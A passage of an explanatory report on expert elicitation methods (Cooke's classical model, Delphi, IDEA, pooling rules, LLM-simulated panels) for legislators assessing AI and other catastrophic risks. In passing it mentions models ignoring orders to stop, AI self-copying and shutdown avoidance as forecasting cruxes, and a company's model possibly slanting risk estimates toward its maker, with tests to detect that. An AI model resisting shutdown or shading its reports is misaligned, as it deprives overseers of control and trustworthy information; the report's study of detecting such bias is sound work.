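| Carla | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
| Erin | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 21% |
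| Dev | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 1.65 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

Dev's information score is three times Carla's, which is about as large a gap as analysts usually see within a panel. But his *C* is more than 8,000 times lower than hers, so his narrow ranges cannot make up for it. The formula has no term for professional position, so even running a national laboratory would not raise his weight.

To set the cut-off α, the analyst tries each expert's *C* as the cut-off, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. The cut-off also makes the weights a proper scoring rule over a large number of seeds, so experts can expect the most weight by stating what they believe. In a popular variant called item weights, *I* comes from the question at hand instead of the average over the seeds,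 so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less on that question.

The combined answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Suppose the committee asks how many months a reactor would stay shut after an accident, and wants the chance of more than 12. Carla's distribution implies 10%, Erin's 30% and Dev's 95%. With the weights in the table, the combined chance is 14%, whereas equal weights would give 45%. The analyst should report all three experts' figures beside the 14%, so that members learn that one expert considers a long shutdown almost certain. Dev may have noticed something that the others missed, and a member can ask him about it.

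Colson and Cooke describe a real case involving species that ships have carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seeds and 41 targets. The seeds covered matters such as fishing and water costs in 2006, for which agencies later published the figures. The experts' calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Two experts received all the weight, and their combination scored 0.93, while an equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.04. The two combinations' middle estimates hardly differed, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

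The researchers put the damage at about $138 million a year, which let them compare policies. Closing the St. Lawrence Seaway to ocean-going ships, for example, would take 49 years to pay off. Many of the target questions were about what the lakes would have been like if the ships had never brought the species, so nobody can ever check those answers.

### Evidence that the weights help

The most thorough tests use professional studies done since 2006. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyzes 33 of them, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. The individual experts did badly. Colson and Cooke (2018) report that only 87 of 320 scored above 0.05 for calibration, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

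Performance weights gave a higher combined score (*C* × *I* for the combination) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison was in-sample, meaning the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them, which can favor performance weights.

A fairer test would score the combined answers to the target questions, but the true answers are rarely known in time, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. They set the weights on about 80% of a study's seeds, tested the combination on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seeds). Performance weights outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If they were no better than equal weights, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about 1 in 1,000. But the performance-weighted score was typically only 1.4 times the equal-weight score, compared with 3.4 times in-sample.

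By 2020, the collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights on the same kind of test in 42 of them. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On seeds not used to set the weights, the equal-weight combinations were slightly better calibrated, with an average *C* of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Lawmakers who mainly want to avoid being surprised by an outcome outside the range could reasonably prefer the wider, equal-weight ranges.

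Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the middle values came to the truth. Averaging the experts' middle values, a common shortcut, produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combinations and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight combinations. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, since moving from performance weights to equal weights raised the typical error by only about 13%.

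The researchers also tested whether the differences between experts were more than luck. For each seed, they shuffled the answers at random among the panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If luck explained who scored well, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. The results are good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others, at least on questions like the seeds.

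### Critics and replies

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen first raised the problem of in-sample testing. He removed one seed at a time, used the others to set the weights, and tested the combination on the missing seed. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, and gave a coin example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. That forecast is then scored against the removed tail. The example shows that Clemen's test was unfair, but it doesn't show that Cooke's method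 works.

Other researchers have had mixed results. One team ran remove-one tests on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found none when it extended the work to 40 studies. Colson and Cooke point out that the team's figures don't match those of the original studies. Another team tested every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45.

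Cooke designed the method and co-wrote most of the papers that defend it. Those papers also mostly judge the combinations by *C* × *I*, the quantity the method is built to maximize. In the analysis of 62 studies, the performance-weighted middle value was closer to the truth than the equal-weight one in 74% of test predictions. This partly addresses the concern about the measure, because the method does not directly reward closeness.

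A test led by other researchers supports a more cautious conclusion. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used forecasts by 58 experts, in eight groups, of 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching at a particular reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve on equal weights but that nobody can count on this in advance. They also showed that the calibration score can change sharply with a single answer. With 13 seeds, one more miss lowers the score from 0.93, the best possible, to 0.53.

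The weights can be just as unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, the leading expert had 77% of the weight on 23 seed questions. Removing one seed could lower that to 41% or raise it to 100%, depending on the seed. Because the choice of seeds matters so much, the two sides in a legislature would probably fight over it. They could settle the list before anyone answers, when neither side knows whom it will favor. This may still be slow, since Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the seeds often takes longer than writing them.

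Performance weights did worse than equal weights in seven of the 33 cross-validated studies. In the worst case, a study on the effectiveness of surgery, their score was less than half as high. Colson and Cooke suggest running the cross-validation in each new study and considering equal weights if performance weights do worse. They also found that performance weights help more when at least one expert is well calibrated. About a fifth of the panels had no expert with a calibration score above 0.05, and reweighting can't help such a panel much.

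Legislators may object more to the number of experts who end up with no weight. In 15 of the 33 studies, the version that uses the same weights for every question gave all the weight to one expert. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight still helps set the range of plausible values, and that the remaining experts have usually covered the same knowledge. This reply may satisfy statisticians, but a committee that invited twelve experts and published only one's opinion would look as if it had picked a favorite. Publishing the equal-weight combination as well would help, particularly when the two combinations agree.

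The method also takes time, both to find seed questions and to interview experts. It needs an analyst who understands the statistics and can explain them to officials, who must then explain them to their superiors. Cooke and colleagues think qualified analysts are harder to find than time. They add that most of the effort usually goes into writing clear questions, which any elicitation should do. A legislature without technical staff would probably have to hire a contractor to use the method.

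### What seeds reveal about a motivated answer

Cooke chose a proper scoring rule partly to discourage experts from "gaming" the system with slanted answers (Cooke 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*). An expert who wants influence has good reason to answer the seed questions honestly, because slanted answers will probably lower her score.

This protection doesn't cover the target questions. An engineer at a reactor company might earn a large weight by giving excellent ranges for shutdowns at other companies' plants, then understate the risk of her own company's new design. If the truth about that design won't come out for decades, she would face no penalty. Her honest answers to the seed questions would also give her slanted answer more influence.

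Item weights make this worse because they depend on how narrow an expert's range is on the target question itself, where nobody can check whether her confidence is justified. If she honestly believes 30, 50 and 70 but reports 40, 50 and 60, she roughly doubles her weight before scaling. For panels of interested experts, keeping each expert's weight the same across all questions is probably safer.

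Seeds are more useful against bias that an expert doesn't know she has. If years in an industry have taught her to expect good news, her answers to seeds about past failures should show it. But *C* doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose the analyst words ten seeds so that a higher number always means more harm. An engineer underestimates harm, so the true answers fall mostly in the upper two of her four ranges, with counts of (0, 2, 5, 3). A campaigner overestimates it, and his counts are (3, 5, 2, 0). Both get a *C* of about 0.04. The analyst should show the committee the four counts as well as the score. Ten seeds are too few to prove a bias, but they are enough to suggest a question for the hearing.

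The analyst can also mix the seeds and targets in random order. Hanea and Nane note that experts may not recognize seeds about the future, and an expert who can't tell which questions count toward her score risks lowering it whenever she slants an answer. This works for a question about next year's accident figures but not for one about human extinction, which no one would mistake for a seed. None of the large validation studies compared experts who had a stake with experts who did not, so we can only guess how well these precautions work.

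### Events without precedent

The standard method handles quantities, such as months or dollars, but committees often want the probability of an event. Hanea and Nane say that Cooke's version for events has had few applications, needs many more seed questions, and isn't in the standard software. An analyst can usually avoid these problems by asking for a quantity instead. To find the chance that an accident in the next ten years will cost more than $100 billion, the analyst can ask the panel to estimate the cost of the worst accident in that period and read the probability off their answers.

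This trick fails for small probabilities. The experts don't describe the shape of the top 5% of their distributions, so the software spreads that 5% evenly between their 95% value and the end of the plausible range. If the catastrophe lies in that top 5%, whether its calculated probability is 1% or 0.1% depends mostly on where the range ends. The analyst could also ask for a 99% value, but only one true answer in a hundred should fall above a well-calibrated expert's 99% value, so ten or fifteen seed questions are too few to test it.

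There may also be no expertise to find, as Morgan warned. Colson and Cooke say this can happen when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The risks of AI depend on what companies, governments and criminals do, as well as on the technology.

For AI, an analyst would want seed questions about quantities that someone will publish within a few months. Two of the questions that replaced p(doom) in the previous section could be used as seeds if the experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% values instead of one probability. The table lists these two and a third possible seed.

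| Possible seed | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR's highest published figure three months from now | Judgment about how fast AI improves | Whether better AI causes disasters |
| The FBI's next annual total for losses from cyber-enabled crime | Judgment about how misuse turns into losses | Attacks of a kind that has never happened |
| The share of runs in a government laboratory's next test in which a model ignores an order to stop | Judgment about how models behave in tests | How more capable models behave outside tests |

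A panel would need ten or more of these, spread across the subjects that the targets cover. The analyst would also have to watch for inside knowledge, because employees of an AI company may already have seen its unpublished test results. A seed about those results would then measure their access instead of their judgment. Using seeds about several companies' models would reduce that advantage.

Suppose an expert does well on all the test questions and then puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 8%. The committee has learned that she knows how unsure to be about figures due this year but, as with the near-term forecasts in the previous section, much less about whether to believe the 8%. A weighted average of several such answers would look more scientific than a list of them, but it would not be much better tested.

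The method is better suited to the steps that lead to a disaster. The cyberattack model in the previous section needs three quantities: the number of attacking groups, the attempts each makes in a year, and the share of attempts that get in. Security firms and agencies hold unpublished figures for similar quantities, which could supply the seed questions. A committee could use performance weights for those inputs and show members each expert's unweighted answer for any step that has no comparable data.

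## Delphi, other panel methods and ways to combine estimates

When an analyst can't find good seed questions, they can't weight experts by performance, so every expert starts with equal weight. The group can still improve on its first guesses if the experts learn from one another before giving final answers, provided that the loudest or most senior expert doesn't decide the outcome. Careful pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule, can also help.

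### The RAND bombing experiment

Around 1951, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of roughly the Nagasaki size the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered questionnaires separately over five rounds, about a week apart, and received information about the group's answers along the way. The researchers hoped to get "the most reliable opinion consensus" from the group, as Dalkey and Helmer put it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

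The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the fifth round, they ranged from 167 to 360 (Mukherjee, 2017, *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*), so the ratio of the highest to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2. The median rose from 200 to 276. Nobody learned the right answer, and the experts could have talked to one another between rounds.

In this procedure, which became known as Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) wanted it to reduce three problems with ordinary committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, though talkative members are no more likely to know the subject. Much of the discussion is irrelevant or repetitive, and members feel pressure to compromise. With anonymous questionnaires, nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor. A researcher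 who summarizes the answers can leave out digressions. The median serves as the group's answer, so members don't have to compromise to reach one.

In a typical Delphi exercise, the researcher sends all the experts the median estimate and the range covering the middle half of the estimates. Experts outside that range have to justify their estimates. The researcher circulates their reasons, collects counterarguments, and lets everyone revise. A committee could run a two-round version by mail. The written questions that senators already send after a hearing would be the first round, and staff could send back an anonymous summary for the second.

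Anonymity has a drawback when the experts have a stake in the outcome. A panelist who reads an anonymous comment that containment failures are rarer than the literature suggests would want to know whether its writer works for the reactor's manufacturer. Staff could tell the panel which interests its members have without linking those interests to particular answers, and keep the full record for the committee.

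### Agreement and conformity

Answers nearly always converge in Delphi, but it is hard to know why. Dalkey describes an experiment in which 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw the group's results, and answered again. Researchers told a control group of 11 to reconsider without feedback or a reminder of their earlier answers. The control group converged about as much as the feedback group on all but two questions, and its second answers were just as accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reconsidering, which a committee could easily arrange by asking each witness the same question again a week later.

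*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, argued that agreement among Delphi panelists is often mere conformity. Once panelists see the median, they in effect know the "correct" answer, and holdouts may give in to spare everyone another dull round. Sackman compared Delphi to a 1930s psychology experiment in which people in a dark room judged how far a point of light moved. The light only seemed to move, but people who heard one another's answers soon agreed on a distance.

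Sackman also cited a study from the same decade in which people forecast the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Among those given no data, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 100,000 to 1 million. The researcher gave another group the true past figures, the latest of which was about 35,000, and 83% of them forecast between 30,000 and 40,000. False figures that were five times too high produced almost as much agreement, with 76% of forecasts between 150,000 and 200,000.

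Real Delphi panels have also agreed on wrong answers. One panel of seven tried to predict the winner of the 1952 US presidential election and converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower in a landslide. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Experiments on accuracy are more favorable to Delphi. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, put about 350 general-knowledge questions to 14 groups of students. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's answer more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. Sackman objected that Dalkey had handicapped the face-to-face groups by picking their discussion leaders at random. He cited a study of staffing estimates for software projects in which face-to-face groups did substantially better.

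Rowe and Wright later reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi did better than pooling the answers of people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. The laboratory versions often differed from the original in how much the panelists knew and what feedback they received, and Rowe and Wright thought a properly run Delphi might do even better.

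This record rebuts part of Sackman's criticism. If panelists only drifted toward the median, the median would hardly change, and Delphi could not consistently outperform a simple pooling of first-round answers. But a narrow final range is poor evidence that the answer is right. A committee should see the first-round answers alongside the final ones. If the range shrank and nobody gave a new reason, members should rely on the wider first-round range.

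### IDEA and the Sheffield method

The IDEA protocol from the first section keeps Delphi's private first and final answers but lets the experts talk in between. The discussion is meant to show whether people disagree about the evidence or have merely read the question differently. They don't have to agree at the end. When the target is a quantity, the organizers put four questions to each expert, in this order:

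1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The last question lets an expert choose a range she can picture and then say how likely it is to contain the true value, which many people find easier than producing a 90% range.

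The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks a damaged reactor would stay shut for at least 4 months and at most 16, with a best guess of 8, and is 60% confident in that range. To turn it into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 8 − 1.5 × 4 = 2 months and the upper end 8 + 1.5 × 8 = 20 months. This is crude, since the width of her range may not grow in proportion to her confidence, but comparing her 60% range with a colleague's 90% range would be worse. For the probability of a single event, analysts using IDEA normally drop the fourth question and ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates.

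Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield method, which relies more on discussion. Experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the results, leads a discussion, and asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all the judgments and hearing all the arguments. The experts settle on one probability distribution for that observer, without voting or averaging.

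Asking experts how an impartial outsider would weigh their arguments seems well suited to people with a stake. A company engineer and a campaigner who would never concede a point to each other might still agree on what the outsider would think. But each could also insist that any impartial person would take her side, and the method lets some people dominate the discussion, which Delphi tried to prevent. Much depends on the facilitator, whom both parties in a legislature would have to trust. The committee should publish the experts' private judgments with the agreed distribution, because a single distribution can conceal a deep split.

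### Eleven worried people and eleven skeptics

Discussion should help most when people disagree because they have misunderstood each other or know different facts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the subject of AI risk with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields. The organizers found them through staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

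Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population under 1 million, or its annual economic output under $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

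| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Persuasion explains little of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

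The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. They concentrated on questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected that, for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

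The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The near-term economic effects of AI, which are widely debated in public, would not have changed either group's views much.

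The two groups were much closer on the long run. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance, over the next thousand years, of a broader set of disasters that included a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median concerned participant put that chance at 40%. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. A committee that heard only the 0.12% and 20% estimates would miss that much of the dispute was about timing.

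Some of the skeptics seemed to think that even a small risk could justify action. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of a disaster that killed 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The study recruited 22 people because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such views are or which side is right. But it is good evidence that more hearing time would not have brought these two groups together.

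### Four estimates and three pooling rules

Suppose four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 50%, 33%, 1% and 0.1%. The average is about 21%. The median is 17%, halfway between the two middle answers. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the four answers become 1, 0.493, 0.0101 and 0.0010. The fourth root of their product is 0.047, which converts back to a probability of 0.047/1.047, or about 4.5%.

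If a law were justified only when the risk exceeded 10%, the average and the median would support passing it, but the geometric mean would not. The three results also change differently when an expert exaggerates or the committee invites someone else.

| Change to the panel | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% | 4.5% |
| The lowest expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 21% | 17% | 0.8% |
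| The highest expert says 99% instead of 50% | 33% | 17% | 13% |
| A fifth expert says 40% | 25% | 33% | 7.4% |
| A fifth expert says 0.5% | 17% | 1% | 2.9% |

The average is the right answer if lawmakers think one of the experts has the correct probability but have no idea which one. Also, if each expert's probabilities for separate causes add up to her total, the averages for those causes add up to the average total, which the other two rules don't guarantee. But low answers hardly affect the average when the danger is rare. If one expert in four says 50%, the average stays above 12.5% even if the others say one in a billion.

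The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if the experts are all judging similar evidence and their estimates are off by multiples, with one ten times too high and another ten times too low. Another advantage is that if a new report doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't true of the average. But a single tiny number can greatly lower the result, and a single zero makes it zero. An interested expert who wants the risk to look small could easily exploit this.

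The median is the hardest to manipulate by exaggerating, so it is a sensible default when experts have a stake. It works badly when a panel splits into two camps with nobody in between, as this one does. Inviting one more expert can then move the median to 33% or to 1% (last two rows of the table), so interested parties would fight over who is invited instead of over the numbers.

The choice of averaging method could make a large difference. If an analyst treated the two final medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's project, 20% and 0.12%, as two experts' answers, the average would be about 10% and the geometric mean of the odds would correspond to a probability of about 1.7%.

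A committee should choose its rule before anyone answers, since afterward each side will favor the rule that suits it. It should also publish the individual answers. Nobody on the panel of four believes anything close to 21%, 17% or 4.5%. Four experts who all said 21% would produce the same average, but with the divided panel, members should find out what the expert at 50% and the expert at 0.1% disagree about, because settling that could change the decision. Reports on Delphi studies often leave out the individual answers. Sackman complained that their charts showed only the middle half of the answers, which hid the experts who disagreed most.

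### Panels in AI risk modeling

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed using expert panels to supply numbers for models of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes IDEA as a modified form of Delphi. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each step of a cyberattack. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' distributions and runs them through the model to produce a range of possible annual damage. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also call for structured elicitation that includes calibration.

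In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and that researchers have no consensus on what it is. They also mention the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

Delphi panels also take time and money. According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The AI systems that the experts are assessing can change a good deal in that time. Lorenz and Fritz therefore replaced the experts with language models. They gave one model five expert personas, had each persona estimate a quantity and explain its estimate, had the model write an anonymous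 summary, and then ran another round.

To test the accuracy of such panels, they used three sets of published scores showing how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one score at a time and had the personas estimate it from the others in a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from simply averaging the other agents' scores. The estimated ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

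The researchers also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where every panel was unsure. In a study of ransomware, the personas' explanations helped the researchers trace a persistent gap to an ambiguous question, and clearer wording brought the estimates into agreement. A committee could already use simulated panels to find faulty questions before sending them to people.

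Lawmakers should be more careful about using the models' numerical estimates. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack that nobody has tried. The models' agreement with human experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learned partly from what experts have written. Five personas of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so counting them as five experts in an average would give that model five times the weight of one expert.

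Other AI systems have done well on questions about real events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports on a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. A legislature could therefore use AI to get, within hours, near-term forecasts about as good as a professional team's. The contest is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

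### Whether a company's model is a disinterested panelist

A language model's probability estimates may favor the company that built it, even though the model owns no shares and has no career to protect. The company chose the model's training data and decided which answers to reward. If the company sells AI, it gains when lawmakers conclude that AI is safe, or that only its rivals' products are dangerous. It could tilt the model's answers on purpose, or do so accidentally by, for example, training the model to sound reassuring about its own safety. A committee should therefore treat the model's probabilities as it would those of the company's employees, as possibly useful but from an interested party.

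Outsiders can test an AI model thousands of times, an advantage it has over an employee. Committee staff could describe an incident at the company that made the model, ask the model for the probability of a worse one within a year, and then ask again using a competitor's name. If the model gives lower probabilities whenever its maker is named, the committee has found a bias that would be hard to demonstrate in a human witness.

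Removing the names would be worse. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the identities of the agents and the tests, the panels' estimates became useless, and on two of the three tests they tended to be high where the truth was low. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement. The models were relying on what they knew about particular AI systems, and a preference for one company could influence their estimates in the same way.

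Comparing models from several companies, including ones with downloadable weights, would help expose favoritism toward one maker. It would do less to expose a bias that all the models share, which could arise because most of those companies want people to keep buying AI. A lobbyist who runs a model can try fifty wordings and submit only the most convenient number, so the legislature's own staff should write the prompts, run them, and publish every result. They should report the models' answers separately from those of the human panel.

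## How an interest can bend testimony, and the rules against it

When a company's chief scientist testifies, legislative staff have to judge how her stake may have affected her testimony and what, if anything, would correct for it. They can't check her for bias the way they can check the company's AI model, by swapping the names in a question and running it again.

### Four ways a stake can change an answer

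The crudest effect is lying, as when a witness who believes a risk is 20% tells the committee it is 1%. A more cautious witness might shade her answer, saying 5% when she considers anything from 5 to 20% reasonable. She could also select her evidence, describing the 12 safety tests that a product passed but not the eight it failed. Or her position may have shaped her beliefs, so that she sincerely estimates the risk at 1%.

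Sincere bias may be more common than lying, though members probably worry most about lying. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, says that most people picture a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, but research suggests that the resulting bias is more often unconscious. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, cites surveys that asked doctors which treatment they would want if they had early prostate cancer. Among male surgeons, 79% chose surgery, while 92% of radiation oncologists chose radiation, although the two treatments have similar five-year results. Money can hardly explain these answers, because the doctors were choosing treatment for themselves.

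Scoring, oaths and disclosure work on different effects.

| Effect | Scoring past forecasts | Oath | Disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Deters it if the answer comes out soon and the witness cares about her score | Deters false statements of fact, but hardly affects probabilities | Warns members that she has a motive |
| Shading | Deters it only slightly | Almost no effect | Suggests the direction, but not the size |
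| Selective evidence | No direct effect | Helps if a member asks about what is missing | Suggests what to ask for |
| Sincere belief | Can reveal it through seed questions | No effect | Suggests the direction, but not the size |

Shading a probability estimate is hard to deter because the penalty is so small. An expert who believes the probability is 10% but reports 5% expects to worsen her Brier score by only 0.0025.

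Members can do more about selective evidence. A witness who describes 12 successful tests and leaves out the failed ones has said nothing false. But if a member asks whether the product failed any tests, the witness must reveal the failures, decline to answer, or lie about a fact that investigators can check.

### What a biased witness can credibly say

A witness who is willing to mislead a committee can still be worth hearing if members know roughly what she wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a witness can convey when she can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

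In a simple version, the right strictness for a safety rule lies somewhere between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a ban), and every value is equally likely. A campaigner knows the right value, but the committee doesn't. The committee wants to set the rule at that value, the campaigner wants it 0.1 stricter, and both know what the other wants.

If committee members took the expert's figures at face value, she would add 0.1 to each. If they responded by subtracting 0.1, she would add 0.2, and so on, so they can't trust any exact figure. But she can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The committee's best choice is then the middle of the range she names, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper.

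Lawmakers set the rule at 0.15 if the expert says "below 0.3" and at 0.65 if she says "above 0.3". When the right value is 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". When the right value is 0.4, she wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so she truthfully says "above 0.3". She can't exaggerate slightly, because her only way to exaggerate would move the rule from 0.15 to 0.65.

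The boundary has to be the point at which she doesn't care which message she sends. If the boundary is *a* and her bias is *b*, the rule she wants there, *a* + *b*, must be halfway between the committee's two choices:

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2]

This gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*, or 0.3 for a bias of 0.1. At a bias of 0.25 the boundary reaches zero. A witness with at least that much bias would always say "above", so members would learn nothing from her.

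A witness with a smaller bias can credibly say more. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) shows that a witness with a bias of 0.025 can credibly send four messages, with boundaries between them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The committee's average squared error would be 0.083 without a witness, 0.031 with a witness of bias 0.1, and 0.008 with one of bias 0.025.

Real committees don't know a witness's bias precisely, so they can't calculate the boundaries. Even so, if a witness has a moderate stake, the model supports relying on whether she calls a danger large or small and giving much less weight to whether she says 12% or 18%.

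### Hearing both sides

Krishna and Morgan found that, in this model, a second witness who leans the same way as the first adds nothing, and the committee does best to hear only the less biased of the two. By this logic, a panel of three executives from the same industry could be no more informative than the least biased of them alone.

Hearing a second witness with the opposite bias helps, even if neither can prove anything. For example, an industry witness who wants a looser rule could give a probability first, followed by the campaigner. If the campaigner's figure is at least 0.2 higher, the committee adopts it. Otherwise it adopts the industry figure.

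Suppose the right value is 0.5 and the industry witness says so. The campaigner wants 0.6, but she can only reply with a figure at least 0.2 higher than his. Her lowest reply, 0.7, is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is, so she has no reason to object. If he says 0.4 instead, she can reply with 0.6 and get what she wants. He would then face a stricter rule than if he had told the truth, so he has reason to tell it. This works whenever the right value is below 0.8. Above that, she has no room to reply with a figure 0.2 higher.

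Opposed witnesses can be useful together even when each would be useless alone. If their biases are 0.3 in opposite directions, the committee learns the exact value whenever that value is below 0.4. If both biases are 0.5 or more, the committee learns nothing. The journal version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth, though the five-minute turns in a US hearing leave little time for such a debate.

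The result depends on both witnesses knowing the right answer, because the campaigner catches the industry witness's understatement by comparing it with the truth. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so an exchange between two witnesses who disagree about it may only show how far apart they are, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project. The model also has another possible outcome, in which members ignore all the witnesses, who then have no reason to be informative. A committee that treats all interested testimony as worthless may therefore discourage witnesses from giving useful testimony.

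Lawmakers can learn more from evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats talk with no consequences for lying and evidence that nobody can fake as two ends of a continuum. Sworn testimony about facts falls between them, because witnesses can lie but take a risk if they do.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts studied evidence that witnesses can hide but can't fake. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the result, the witnesses together reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. With the 20 safety tests, the company would show the 12 passes, and a campaigner who had the full results would show the eight failures.

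A well-informed committee might not need the campaigner. If members know that the company ran 20 tests, they can treat every missing result as a failure, so the company has to show every pass to avoid looking worse than it is. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between witnesses may be unnecessary when decision-makers are this sophisticated, and is not generally enough when they aren't.

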